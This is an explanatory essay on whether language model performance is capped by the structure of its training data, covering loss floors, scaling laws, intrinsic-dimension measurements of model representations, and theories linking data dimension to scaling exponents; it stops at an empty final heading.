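# Is language model performance bounded by the structure of the training data?

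## What does it mean to say that the training data bound a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of it. Developers train one by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, until those probabilities match a very large body of existing writing as closely as possible. Since about 2020, much of the improvement in these models has come from using more parameters, more text and more computation. Whether this scaling will keep helping is disputed. One objection is that a model that learns only to match its training text can at best match it perfectly, after which more scale cannot improve it. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, writes that probably the most common critique of language models is that they have some fundamental limitation.

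The objection runs several claims together. Telling them apart takes a little machinery.

### Tokens, prediction and the stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its web text averaged 1.4 tokens per word. In next-token prediction, the model takes a run of tokens (the context), scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. To produce text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process.

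A model that only predicts the next token also determines the probabilities of whole texts. The probability of a three-token text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and the same multiplication works at any length. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) states formally that every next-token model defines a distribution over whole sequences, and that every distribution over sequences corresponds to some next-token model.

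The data distribution is the set of probabilities with which sequences of tokens occur in the source of the training text. Nobody can find it by counting, because there are far more possible sequences than tokens in any corpus. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2.5 billion two-token sequences and about 127 trillion three-token sequences, while the corpus of Kaplan and colleagues had about 23 billion tokens. Most long contexts appear once or never, so a model has to estimate their continuations from patterns they share with other contexts. Researchers test these estimates on text from the same source that the model was not trained on.

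All of this describes pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training. Pike (2024), in *LLMs Aren't Just "Trained On the Internet" Anymore*, notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was basically a product of internet text, whereas by 2022 developers were also using custom human feedback to train models to follow instructions. More recently they have added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem and an automatic check scores its attempts, for example by running a test suite or comparing them with a known answer. The blogger Beren (2025), in *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience*, regards instruction training as training the same predictor on a different distribution, and reinforcement learning as prediction on data that keep changing. The argument for a bound, in its plain form, is about pre-training on a fixed distribution.

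### What the loss measures

A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if that probability was 1 and grows as the probability falls. The average over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is the natural logarithm (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

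Write p for the true probabilities of the next token and q for the model's. The loss is then −Σ p log q. Adding and subtracting Σ p log p splits it in two:

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that remains for someone who knows the true probabilities. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p.

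For example, suppose a diary records each day's weather as one token, "sun" or "rain", and three days in four are sunny. For a model with no information about earlier days, the entropy is 0.811 bits per token. The table gives the loss of four such models, which differ only in the probability they assign to "sun".

| Model's probability of "sun" | Loss (bits) | Entropy of the data | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
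| 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| 0.75 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.000 |
| 0.90 | 0.944 | 0.811 | 0.133 |
| 0.99 | 1.672 | 0.811 | 0.861 |

The model that uses the true frequency has a loss equal to the entropy, and no choice of q gives a lower loss. The overconfident models have a higher loss because they do badly on rainy days. "Sun" is the most likely outcome under three of the four models, so their best guesses are right equally often, although one of them has twice the loss of another.

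Now suppose the model can see yesterday's entry, and that a sunny day follows a sunny day nine times in ten and a rainy day follows a rainy day seven times in ten, which is consistent with three sunny days in four. The best achievable loss on the same diary drops from 0.811 to 0.572 bits because the model has more context. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that, for a context of n tokens, the lowest possible loss is the conditional entropy of the next token given those n. This entropy depends only on the data and falls as n grows.

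That lowest value is the loss floor, or irreducible loss. Any loss above the floor is excess loss, which a better model can remove.

### Scaling laws and saturation

The identity is exact, but it doesn't show how fast training removes the excess. To estimate that, researchers fit formulas to the losses of many models. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the standard network design for language, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell as a power of model size, data or computation, as long as the other two were not in short supply. Each doubling of the parameters, for instance, multiplied the loss by about 0.95. These first formulas had no constant term, so the loss they predict approaches zero as scale increases. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trends must eventually level off, because natural language has non-zero entropy.

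Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, put the constant in when they fitted models of images, video and mathematics problems. They interpreted it as an estimate of the entropy of the data, and the shrinking power-law term as an estimate of the divergence. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 language models and fitted the form that has since become common:

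L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss after training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss approached as N and D both grow without limit. A and B set the size of the two parts of the loss that scaling can remove, and the scaling exponents α and β determine how quickly each part shrinks. Hoffmann and colleagues derive the three terms by comparing three predictors. The best conceivable predictor has loss E. The best transformer with N parameters has a loss higher by A/N^α. A transformer trained in practice has a loss higher by a further B/D^β, because training takes a finite number of steps on a finite sample.

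Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to trade model size against data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computation to make the model larger. For ten times the computation, their fits implied a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and attributed part of the disagreement to how the earlier experiments scheduled the learning rate. Their model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same computing budget. Models built on the earlier recommendation had been trained on too little text for their size, which is different from having learned everything that can be learned from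 text.

The three-term formula is a convenient summary, and researchers dispute its details. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of Hoffmann and colleagues' data and found that the published constants fit it poorly. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) prefer to vary one resource at a time because, they argue, the two-variable formula often fits worse and lacks theoretical support. They still keep the constant term, and warn that fits without it can underestimate the exponents by more than a factor of two.

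A loss curve that follows a power law plus a constant flattens as the data grows, even though the power law still holds. In a hypothetical case with a floor of 2 nats, a starting excess of 0.8 nats above it and an exponent of 0.3, each tenfold increase in data cuts the excess roughly in half, because 10^0.3 is about 2. Four such increases take the loss from 2.8 to about 2.4, 2.2, 2.1 and 2.05. The raw loss seems to have almost stopped improving, but the excess is still a straight line on logarithmic axes.

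Performance saturates when more scale brings almost no gain, and it saturates early if this happens before the fitted scaling law predicts. The slow drop in loss from 2.1 to 2.05 matches the law's prediction, but a loss that stayed at 2.4 through several more tenfold increases in scale would have saturated early.

A curve can also flatten because one resource has stopped growing. If the amount of training text, D, is fixed, a larger model can lower the loss only to E + B/D^β, which is above the floor, E. The newsletter AI Snake Oil raised this worry about running out of text in 2024, arguing that companies were already using all the readily available sources. But the proposed bound from the data's structure would hold even with unlimited text from the same distribution.

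### The argument for a bound, and the four claims in it

Put in premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Pre-training only fits a model to the distribution of its training text.
2. The best possible fit is that distribution itself.
3. The distribution has limited structure, so there is only so much in it to learn.
4. Therefore performance must level off as models come to capture that structure, however far developers scale them.

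Published versions of the argument stress different steps. Beren argues that scaling pre-training alone will not produce superintelligent behaviour, because better scaling means a better approximation to the distribution of web text, which contains no such behaviour. AI Snake Oil argues that if models can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training data, more text will eventually stop helping, because the existing text will already represent every task that it ever will. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, model training under a next-token objective with a fixed distribution and conclude that the capability gained from extra computation shrinks substantially. On their account, even a company that scales exponentially faster than its competitors ends up with little advantage.

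"Limited structure" and "performance" are both ambiguous in the argument. "Limited structure" may refer to geometry, as when people picture text as lying on a low-dimensional surface inside a much larger space, or it may just mean a finite stock of regularities. Beren, in an essay of August 2026, argues that if the data were too simple, a model would learn them perfectly and the gains from scale would end, so scaling needs data with an almost unlimited supply of rarer and harder patterns. "Performance" can only mean loss in the second premise, but most people take the conclusion to be about what models can do. Depending on how one reads these terms, the argument supports any of four claims.

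The floor claim is that the data determine the lowest possible loss. The identity above implies that some floor exists, but how high it is and how far above it current models remain are open questions. Estimates of the entropy of text that do not rely on scaling laws would help answer them, as would fits in which different families of models, trained on the same text, arrive at the same E. Henighan and colleagues state that equating E with entropy assumes an infinitely large transformer could model the data exactly. If it could not, E would partly reflect a limit of the network.

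The rate claim is that the data determine how fast the loss falls. It concerns the exponent of the scaling law and does not imply that improvement stops. An excess loss that halves with every tenfold increase in data never reaches zero, though each halving requires ten times as much data as the one before. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, tied the exponent to the number of independent directions in which the data vary. Cagnetta and colleagues derive it from two statistics of the text: how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance, and how quickly extra context reduces the entropy of the next token. Researchers can test such a theory by measuring the relevant property and predicting the exponent before they train the models. It also helps to vary the text and the model separately to see which changes the exponent.

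The ceiling claim is that, for some task, no amount of scale will raise a model's ability above a certain level. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) formally defines the ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about a task's desired output that the input can resolve. That share is 100% for arithmetic or a fully specified piece of code, and lower for creative writing, where the right answer depends on tastes that the prompt leaves out. This ceiling differs from a floor under the loss. If a text were half coin tosses and half correct sums, the tosses would make its floor high, yet a model that reached the floor would get every sum right. A text that repeats one sentence forever has a floor of practically zero, but a perfect model of it can only repeat that sentence. The relevant evidence on the ceiling claim is therefore task performance as the loss approaches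 its floor, measured separately for tasks with checkable answers and for matters of taste.

The last claim is confinement, which says that a model cannot produce what its data did not contain. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) gives one of the strongest versions, limiting novelty to interpolation within the convex hull of the training corpus, which is roughly the region between the examples. Whether the claim holds depends largely on what "contain" means. On the narrowest reading, a text contains only its own sentences, so any new sentence refutes the claim. On a wider reading, it contains everything in the support of its distribution, meaning every sequence with a non-zero probability of occurring in the source, which could include a great deal that nobody has yet written. Intermediate readings allow a model to recombine known ideas but not add to them. A useful test needs an output that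 experts can verify as correct and that was demonstrably absent from the training text, such as the solution to a problem that was still open when the developers collected their data. It also needs an estimate of how much of the result came from pre-training and how much from later training or from the people who wrote the prompt.

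## Does language lie on a low-dimensional surface?

People who picture the structure of text geometrically usually have in mind the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real data, even when they take many numbers to describe, lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions. A surface is a manifold if every small patch of it looks flat, as the Earth does to someone standing on it, and it can have any number of dimensions. A photograph with a million pixels, for example, is a point in a space of a million dimensions, one for the brightness of each pixel. Most points in that space look like static. Photographs of one head turning from left to right trace a curve through the space, because a single number, the angle of the head, determines the picture.

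The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on the surface. The turning head has an intrinsic dimension of one. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) give the example of phrases that consist of a determiner, a noun and a verb. English has an enormous number of these phrases, but three choices generate them all. If all of language were like this, a model might only have to learn a low-dimensional surface.

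### Where the surface could be

Raw text is a set of separate points, with no token a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog", whereas an image can change gradually as its pixels get brighter. Researchers therefore look for the surface inside a trained model. Each layer of a transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. Models with about 7 billion parameters typically have a width of 4,096. These numbers can vary continuously, and contexts with similar meanings can have vectors that lie close together.

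Sharma and Kaplan define the data manifold by the dataset and the task together. Next-token prediction depends only on the features of a context that are relevant to the next token, so its manifold may have far fewer dimensions than the space of full texts. They add that the manifold may depend on the model's architecture. Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, note that one can estimate the dimension of an image dataset directly, but that of a text dataset only after a model has turned the text into vectors.

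The resulting number therefore describes text as a particular model represents it, and can depend more on the model than on the text. For example, a model that ignored everything except the latest token would map all of literature onto about 50,000 points, one for each entry in its vocabulary.

### The two-nearest-neighbour estimator

Most methods for estimating intrinsic dimension use the distances between neighbouring points. If points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, the number within a distance r of any one of them grows as r^d. Doubling the radius takes in twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a sheet and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. The two-nearest-neighbour estimator, which both Sharma and Kaplan and Lee and colleagues use, gets d from the two closest neighbours of each point:

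1. Run many pieces of text through the model and record one vector for each at a chosen layer.
2. For each vector, measure the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest, and compute the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, which is never less than 1.
3. Assume that the density of points is uniform out to the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/m of the centre, which makes the ratio larger than m, is the smaller ball's share of the volume, m^(−d). The share of points with a ratio of at most m is therefore F(m) = 1 − m^(−d).
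4. Find the d that best fits the observed ratios. The maximum-likelihood answer is the number of points divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of their ratios.

Setting F to one half gives the median ratio, 2^(1/d). The table shows how quickly this ratio approaches 1 as d grows, and how many points it would take to halve the typical distance between neighbours.

| Intrinsic dimension | Median of r₂/r₁ | Points needed to halve neighbour distances |
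|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 1.414 | 4 times as many |
| 10 | 1.072 | 1,024 times as many |
| 50 | 1.014 | about 10^15 times as many |
| 100 | 1.007 | about 10^30 times as many |

On a line, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically twice as far away as its nearest. In 50 dimensions it is typically only 1.4% farther, and in 100 dimensions 0.7%, so distinguishing 50 dimensions from 100 requires distances accurate to a fraction of a percent.

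If the uniformity assumption held exactly, 10,000 independent ratios would be enough to estimate d with a sampling error of about 1%, whether d were 2 or 100. But the assumption is reasonable only if neighbours are so close together that the surface between them is nearly flat and evenly populated. In 50 dimensions no feasible sample is large enough to bring them that close, so curvature, edges and uneven density distort the tiny differences on which the estimate depends.

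The estimated dimension also depends on the scale at which it is measured. A crumpled sheet of paper is three-dimensional at the scale of its thickness, two-dimensional at a few millimetres, and three-dimensional again at the scale of the whole ball. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, handle this with a generalised estimator that compares a point's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour with its distance to its 2k-th. They vary k to find a range where the estimate is stable, usually around k = 32. Doubling or halving k within that range barely changed their results.

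### Dimensions measured in trained models

Cheng and colleagues studied five models from different families, each with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three corpora and recorded the vector of the last token, the only one that can contain information about the whole sequence. The intrinsic dimension of these vectors was on the order of 10, hundreds of times smaller than the width. In four of the models, it rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT, Meta's 2022 model, the peak ran from layer 17 to layer 23. A second, usually smaller peak followed near the end of the network.

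The main peak seems to depend on what the model has learned. Untrained models had no peak, the dimension stayed low at every layer when the researchers shuffled the words of the text, and the peak grew during training in Pythia, a family of models with public training checkpoints. At about the same layers as the peak, small classifiers trained on the vectors reached their best performance at detecting swapped words and out-of-place nouns, and got worse at recovering sentence length. Brain imaging results are consistent with these findings. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of 0.85 between a layer's dimension and how well its vectors predict activity in the brain's language areas. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) found that predictions of visual brain activity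 from image captions were best just after the last high-dimensional phase.

All this makes it hard to treat low dimension as a sign that a model has found the simple underlying structure of language. Sharma and Kaplan expected the best architectures to have the smallest dimension. Across 15 combinations of model and corpus, Cheng and colleagues instead found a weak tendency for models that predicted text better to have higher peaks in dimension (a rank correlation of −0.46 between peak height and loss, p = 0.09). This finding doesn't directly contradict Sharma and Kaplan's theory, which concerns the final layer, because the peaks occur in earlier layers.

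Published estimates also disagree about the size of the number.

| Source | Models | Vectors | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Kaplan | GPT-type models | Hidden-layer activations | At least 90 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Five models of 6.5 to 8 billion parameters | Last token of a 20-token sequence | Order of 10 |
| Lee and colleagues | Pythia (14 million to 12 billion parameters), Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | Last token of a short sentence | Order of 10 |
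| Havrilla and Liao | Small GPT-style models and Pythia | Random tokens, final layer | About 13 to 20 |

Sharma and Kaplan give their figure as a lower bound because high estimates are so uncertain. Havrilla and Liao used a related estimator based on distances out to the twentieth nearest neighbour instead of the second, which might explain part of the gap. Their estimate of the dimension of the Pile, a large mixed corpus, also varied with the model, rising from 15.6 with 410 million parameters to 20.0 with about 12 billion. It fell with longer contexts, from 15.9 for very short sequences to 12.9 at around 1,024 tokens. I would therefore be wary of any argument that depends on a particular value for the dimension of language.

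### What the dimension tracks

To test what affects intrinsic dimension, Lee and colleagues built sentences from a fixed template with 12 open slots and 50 possible words for each. In one dataset they filled every slot independently. In others they tied neighbouring slots in groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three independent choices without changing how often each word occurred. They also made a shuffled copy of every dataset.

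The datasets with more independent choices had higher intrinsic dimensions at every layer. Shuffling the words sharply lowered the intrinsic dimension, even though shuffled text is harder to compress. The researchers also measured the linear dimension, which is the number of straight directions needed to account for 99% of the variation in the vectors. Shuffling the words raised the linear dimension, and in most models it correlated with the size of the compressed text. It also grew in proportion to the model's width, while the intrinsic dimension hardly depended on width. The two measures differ for a circle, for example, which has an intrinsic dimension of one but needs two straight directions to contain it.

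Lee and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension reflects meaningful combination, while linear dimension reflects superficial variety. However, the measured dimension is not a count of choices. The datasets with twelve and three choices had measured dimensions that differed by about 25, not nine. A single choice among 50 words may involve movement along more than one line.

### The dominant axis in the value vectors

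Three companion papers by Vishal Misra of Columbia University and his co-authors describe a more extreme kind of low-dimensional geometry in value vectors, which a transformer's attention step mixes to combine information from different tokens. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) reports that in small transformers trained on artificial problems with known correct probabilities, a single direction accounts for 84–90% of the variation in these vectors. A vector's position along that direction closely follows the uncertainty of the correct answer.

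Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, looked for the same pattern in released language models. They drew 75 prompts from encyclopedia articles, news, fiction, code and general questions, extracted the last-layer value vectors for each prompt's final token, and repeated this with prompts about mathematics only. The table shows the share of variation that the two leading directions explain.

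| Model | Mixed prompts | Mathematics only |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Phi-2 | 60.6% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.4% | 73.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 15–20% | about 80% |
| Pythia-12B | about 19% | about 90% |

These figures are shares of linear variation, not intrinsic dimensions. They are also somewhat unstable. Elsewhere in the same paper, the figure for Phi-2 on mixed prompts is 34%, and the leading direction in Pythia-410M explains 12–25% of the variation instead of the 79.6% in the detailed results. On mixed prompts, the variation is much less concentrated in the larger Pythia model than in the smaller one. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that restricting prompts to mathematics also narrows their vocabulary and syntax, which could itself reduce the variation.

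An intervention on Pythia-410M limits what one can infer from the pattern. Agarwal and colleagues removed the direction associated with uncertainty at five layers while the model was estimating probabilities from examples in its prompt. The correlation between the vectors and the model's uncertainty fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the accuracy of its estimates changed by less than 1%. They conclude that the geometry reflects the inference but does not carry it out. A measure of uncertainty also leaves out most of what a model needs in order to write, since a model can be equally unsure about the next line of a poem and the next step of a proof.

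### Tests that reject a smooth surface

The estimators assume that a surface exists. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested that assumption on the input embeddings of four open models. An input embedding is the vector a model assigns to a token before context modifies it, so each model has exactly one per vocabulary entry.

A surface that can bend sharply enough will pass through any finite set of points, so the hypothesis is testable only with a limit on how tightly the surface curves. Robinson and colleagues chose this limit by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. For each token, they counted the other tokens within a growing radius. If the tokens lie on a surface, the logarithm of this count rises linearly with the logarithm of the radius, and the slope equals the surface's dimension. A significant change of slope within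 the radius this limit allows is evidence against the hypothesis.

They also tested a looser hypothesis, the fibre bundle, which roughly describes a surface with some thickness. Under this hypothesis, the slope may fall as the radius grows beyond the thickness, but it cannot rise.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens that reject a manifold | Rejections of a fibre bundle (small radius, large radius) |
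|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12, 7 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0, 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1, 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0, 0 |

The test rejected the manifold hypothesis at only about one token in a thousand, but a manifold has to be regular everywhere, so a few real exceptions are enough to refute it. The estimated dimension also varied widely from token to token. In GPT-2, the middle half of the tokens had local dimensions between 20 and 531 at small radii and between 8 and 32 at larger ones. Many of the irregular tokens were fragments of words or could appear only at the start of a word. Some tokens that failed the fibre-bundle test, such as "monitor" and "affect", have several meanings or grammatical roles.

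I find this convincing evidence that input embeddings do not lie on a single, gently curved surface. It is weaker evidence about the vectors that Cheng and Lee measured, which the network has already modified using the context. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities can persist into a typical transformer's output, and they calculate that Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B meet those conditions. They did not test whether this makes the models' answers less stable.

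Their tests cannot identify what should replace the manifold either. One candidate is a union of surfaces of different dimensions, like a wire soldered to a metal sheet. Each part is smooth, but their dimensions differ and the join is irregular. Language may have this form, since a railway timetable varies in fewer ways than a novel. The distribution of local dimensions in GPT-2 has at least three distinct peaks, which would fit such a mixture without proving it. If language is such a mixture, a single average dimension could hide the parts that are hardest to learn.

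### Few dimensions, unlimited detail

Low dimension helps explain why text is learnable. Havrilla and Liao point out that error bounds based on the full number of dimensions predict much slower learning than networks achieve, and that bounds based on the intrinsic dimension close much of the gap. In such theories, the intrinsic dimension also influences the scaling exponent.

But low dimension alone doesn't establish the third premise of the argument for a bound, that the data have limited structure and so leave only so much to learn. A language model has to learn both the surface and a function on it that assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point. The surface's dimension is the number of directions along which this function varies, and it doesn't limit how intricate the variation can be. For example, the groove of a vinyl record is one-dimensional, since a single number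 locates any moment of the music, yet it can hold a symphony as easily as one steady note.

Even a coarse description of a low-dimensional surface can be huge. Dividing each of 15 directions into ten intervals produces 10^15 regions, about 700 times the number of tokens on which Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla. Lee and colleagues used a template with 12 slots that generates about 2.4 × 10^20 different sentences. A model can exploit regularities that make most regions predictable from others, but the dimension of the surface doesn't determine how many such regularities there are.

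Havrilla and Liao's theory supports the same point. It assumes a fixed dimension and a limit on how abruptly the function can change, yet its bound on the error still falls toward zero as the data grow. Sharma and Kaplan raise the possibility that the data manifold is shaped like a pancake, with some directions so thin that only very large models can resolve them. Measurements on smaller models would then miss those directions, and a larger model could keep improving by learning them.

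## How would the dimension of the data set the rate of improvement?

The dimension of the surface could determine how fast a model learns from it, though it does not cap what the model can learn. Someone could estimate the temperature at each spot in a region from the nearest thermometer. In d dimensions, halving the distance between thermometers takes 2^d times as many, just as it does for neighbouring data points. In Sharma and Kaplan's theory, a model's parameters correspond to the thermometers.

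### From small cubes to an exponent

The derivation starts with a function f on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. It assumes that f is Lipschitz, meaning that its values at any two points differ by at most a constant, λ, times the distance between them.

1. Cut the cube into small cells of side s. There are s^(−d) of them. If the model spends one parameter on each cell, then N = s^(−d), so s = N^(−1/d).
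2. Give each cell a single value, such as the value of f at its centre. No two points in a cell are farther apart than its diagonal, s√d, so the error is at most λs√d.
3. Square the error to get a loss of at most λ²s²d. Substituting for s shows that the loss falls at least as fast as N^(−2/d).
4. Now fit a sloping plane in each cell instead of a constant. If f is smooth, the plane can match both its value and its slope, and the remaining error comes from curvature, which grows as s². The squared error then falls as s⁴, or N^(−4/d).

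A plane has d + 1 parameters and a constant has one, but this difference changes only the coefficient of the power law. The dimension has a much larger effect through the exponent, which is 4/d. Ten times as many parameters cut the loss by a factor of 10,000 in one dimension, by a factor of ten in four dimensions, and by only 21% in 40 dimensions.

Language models minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error, but the exponent is the same. When two distributions are nearly equal, the divergence between them is roughly proportional to the square of the difference in their probabilities, so it also falls as s⁴. The cross-entropy loss therefore approaches the entropy of the data at this rate, and the law describes the loss in excess of that entropy.

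Sharma and Kaplan apply the result to neural networks by taking two further steps, which they call conjectural. First, they replace the dimension of the raw input with d, the intrinsic dimension of the data manifold. Second, they treat the network as a set of flat pieces, which is accurate for networks built from ReLU units, since these pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network can have many more pieces than parameters, but the pieces cannot all vary independently, so the number of parameters is the better measure of its capacity. They then predict that α, the exponent for model size, is about 4/d.

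### Why the exponent can be larger

The derivation puts an upper limit on the loss, so strictly it predicts only that the exponent α is at least 4/d. The exponent equals 4/d when the function is generic, meaning that it has no special simplicity for a network to exploit.

A function that is a sum of separate parts does have such simplicity. Suppose f adds a function of three variables to a function of three other variables. The inputs vary in six directions, but a network can learn the two parts in separate sub-networks and add their outputs. Each part is three-dimensional, so the exponent should be 4/3 instead of 4/6. In general, the part with the most dimensions should set the rate.

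Improvement can therefore be fast even when the measured dimension is high. A high dimension would guarantee slow improvement only if the function on the surface were as complicated as the dimension allows, and nobody knows whether next-token prediction is that complicated.

### Tests with artificial teachers and images

In *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022), Sharma and Kaplan tested the prediction on functions whose dimension they could control. A randomly initialised teacher network computed a function of 2 to 19 inputs. Student networks of many sizes learned to imitate the teacher from an unlimited supply of random inputs, so they never ran short of data. For each number of inputs, Sharma and Kaplan fitted a power law to the students' losses. They also estimated the intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbours among 12,000 vectors from the students' final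 hidden layer.

If the theory is right, 4/α should equal the measured dimension. The table gives some of the results for cross-entropy loss.

| Inputs to the teacher | 4/α from the students' losses | Measured dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.89 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 2.21 | 2.94 |
| 6 | 4.65 | 5.42 |
| 9 | 7.22 | 8.08 |
| 12 | 9.97 | 10.51 |
| 15 | 11.72 | 12.13 |
| 19 | 13.28 | 13.74 |

The prediction is clearly wrong for the teacher with two inputs, but it agrees well with the results from six inputs upwards. A line fitted to all the results gives a measured dimension of 4.08/α, very close to the predicted 4/α. When a teacher has many inputs, the measured dimension is lower than the number of inputs. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that the estimator may give values that are too low, or that random teachers may not make full use of their inputs.

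The researchers tested the reasoning behind the formula in two ways. First, they changed the loss from the squared error to the error raised to a power p. By the same argument, the exponent should then be 2p/d, and experiments with a seven-dimensional teacher matched this for powers from 1 to 5. Second, they built teachers that were sums of separate functions. A sum of two three-input functions had a measured dimension of 5.52, but 4/α was only 2.46. For a three-input function plus a six-input function, the dimension was 7.86 and 4/α was 5.76, close to the value for the six-input function alone.

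The results for real images were less clear. For small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, 4/α was 17.8 and the measured dimension was 17.0. But these networks had begun to overfit, meaning they fitted accidents of the training set, and 4/α was 14.2 when α was taken from the training loss. The power laws on three other image collections were even less clear.

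### The result for language models

For language, Sharma and Kaplan took the exponent α = 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured for model size, which makes 4/α about 53. They then estimated the dimension from the final hidden layer of a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters and found that it was at least 90.

This satisfies the inequality, but so would any dimension above 53, so the test is weak. If the equality had held at a dimension of 90, the exponent would have been 0.044. Sharma and Kaplan acknowledge that the equality would have been a more exciting result, and they do not know why it fails. The cause might be the structure of the transformer, special structure in the data or an oversimplified theory. The vectors from the model's first attention layer have a dimension of 50 to 80, which would fit the equality well, but Sharma and Kaplan do not use this figure because early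 layers do not necessarily isolate what matters for predicting the next token. Vectors taken from a single continuous passage had a dimension of only about 7.

The exponent has large practical consequences. If α = 4/d, halving the excess loss takes 2^(d/4) times as many parameters.

| Dimension | Exponent | Parameters needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 2 times as many |
| 12 | 0.33 | 8 times as many |
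| 20 | 0.20 | 32 times as many |
| About 53 | 0.076 | About 9,000 times as many |
| 90 | 0.044 | About 6 million times as many |

With an exponent of 0.076, halving the loss of the largest model in the study by Kaplan and colleagues would require increasing its parameters from 1.5 billion to about 14 trillion. Halving it again would require about 125 quadrillion. These increases are very large, but under the law, adding parameters lowers the loss at any model size.

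### When data are scarce

The theory so far applies to a small model trained on unlimited data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended it to the opposite case, in which the model is large enough to fit every training example and the number of examples, D, limits performance.

On a d-dimensional surface, the typical distance from a new point to the nearest of D training examples shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the true function and the model are both Lipschitz, and the model is exactly right at the training examples, its error at a new point is at most proportional to that distance. Bahri and colleagues use this to prove that the loss falls at least as fast as D^(−1/d). They expect the real exponent to be larger, because the loss is at its minimum at each training example. Near an example, it therefore grows with at least the square of the distance, which gives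 an exponent of at least 2/d. For a model that is accurate and piecewise linear, the exponent is 4/d, the same as for scaling with parameters.

They call this regime resolution-limited, because the scarce resource determines how finely the model can resolve the surface. It applies to scaling up either parameters or data while the other is plentiful.

The variance-limited regime arises when a developer increases the resource that is already plentiful. With unlimited data, a model of fixed size would reach some limiting loss. Training on a finite sample of size D adds random error with variance proportional to 1/D, so the gap between the model's loss and this limit shrinks as 1/D, whatever the dimension of the data. Ten times the data removes about nine-tenths of the gap. Similarly, if the dataset is fixed and the network is made wider, the gap to the loss at infinite width shrinks as one over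 the width.

So as a small model trains on more data, its loss drops quickly and then levels off at a value set by the model rather than the data. Researchers have fitted data exponents of about 0.1 to 0.3 for language models, far below 1, which suggests that large training runs have mostly been resolution-limited.

Bahri and colleagues found both regimes, for data and for model size, in standard image networks and in simple linear models that they could solve exactly. Changing the images or adding noise to them strongly affected the resolution-limited exponent, but merging the image categories into broader ones did not, so the exponent seems to depend more on the inputs than on the labels. The precise relation between exponent and dimension held for artificial teachers but was again less clear on standard image collections.

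### A theorem for transformers

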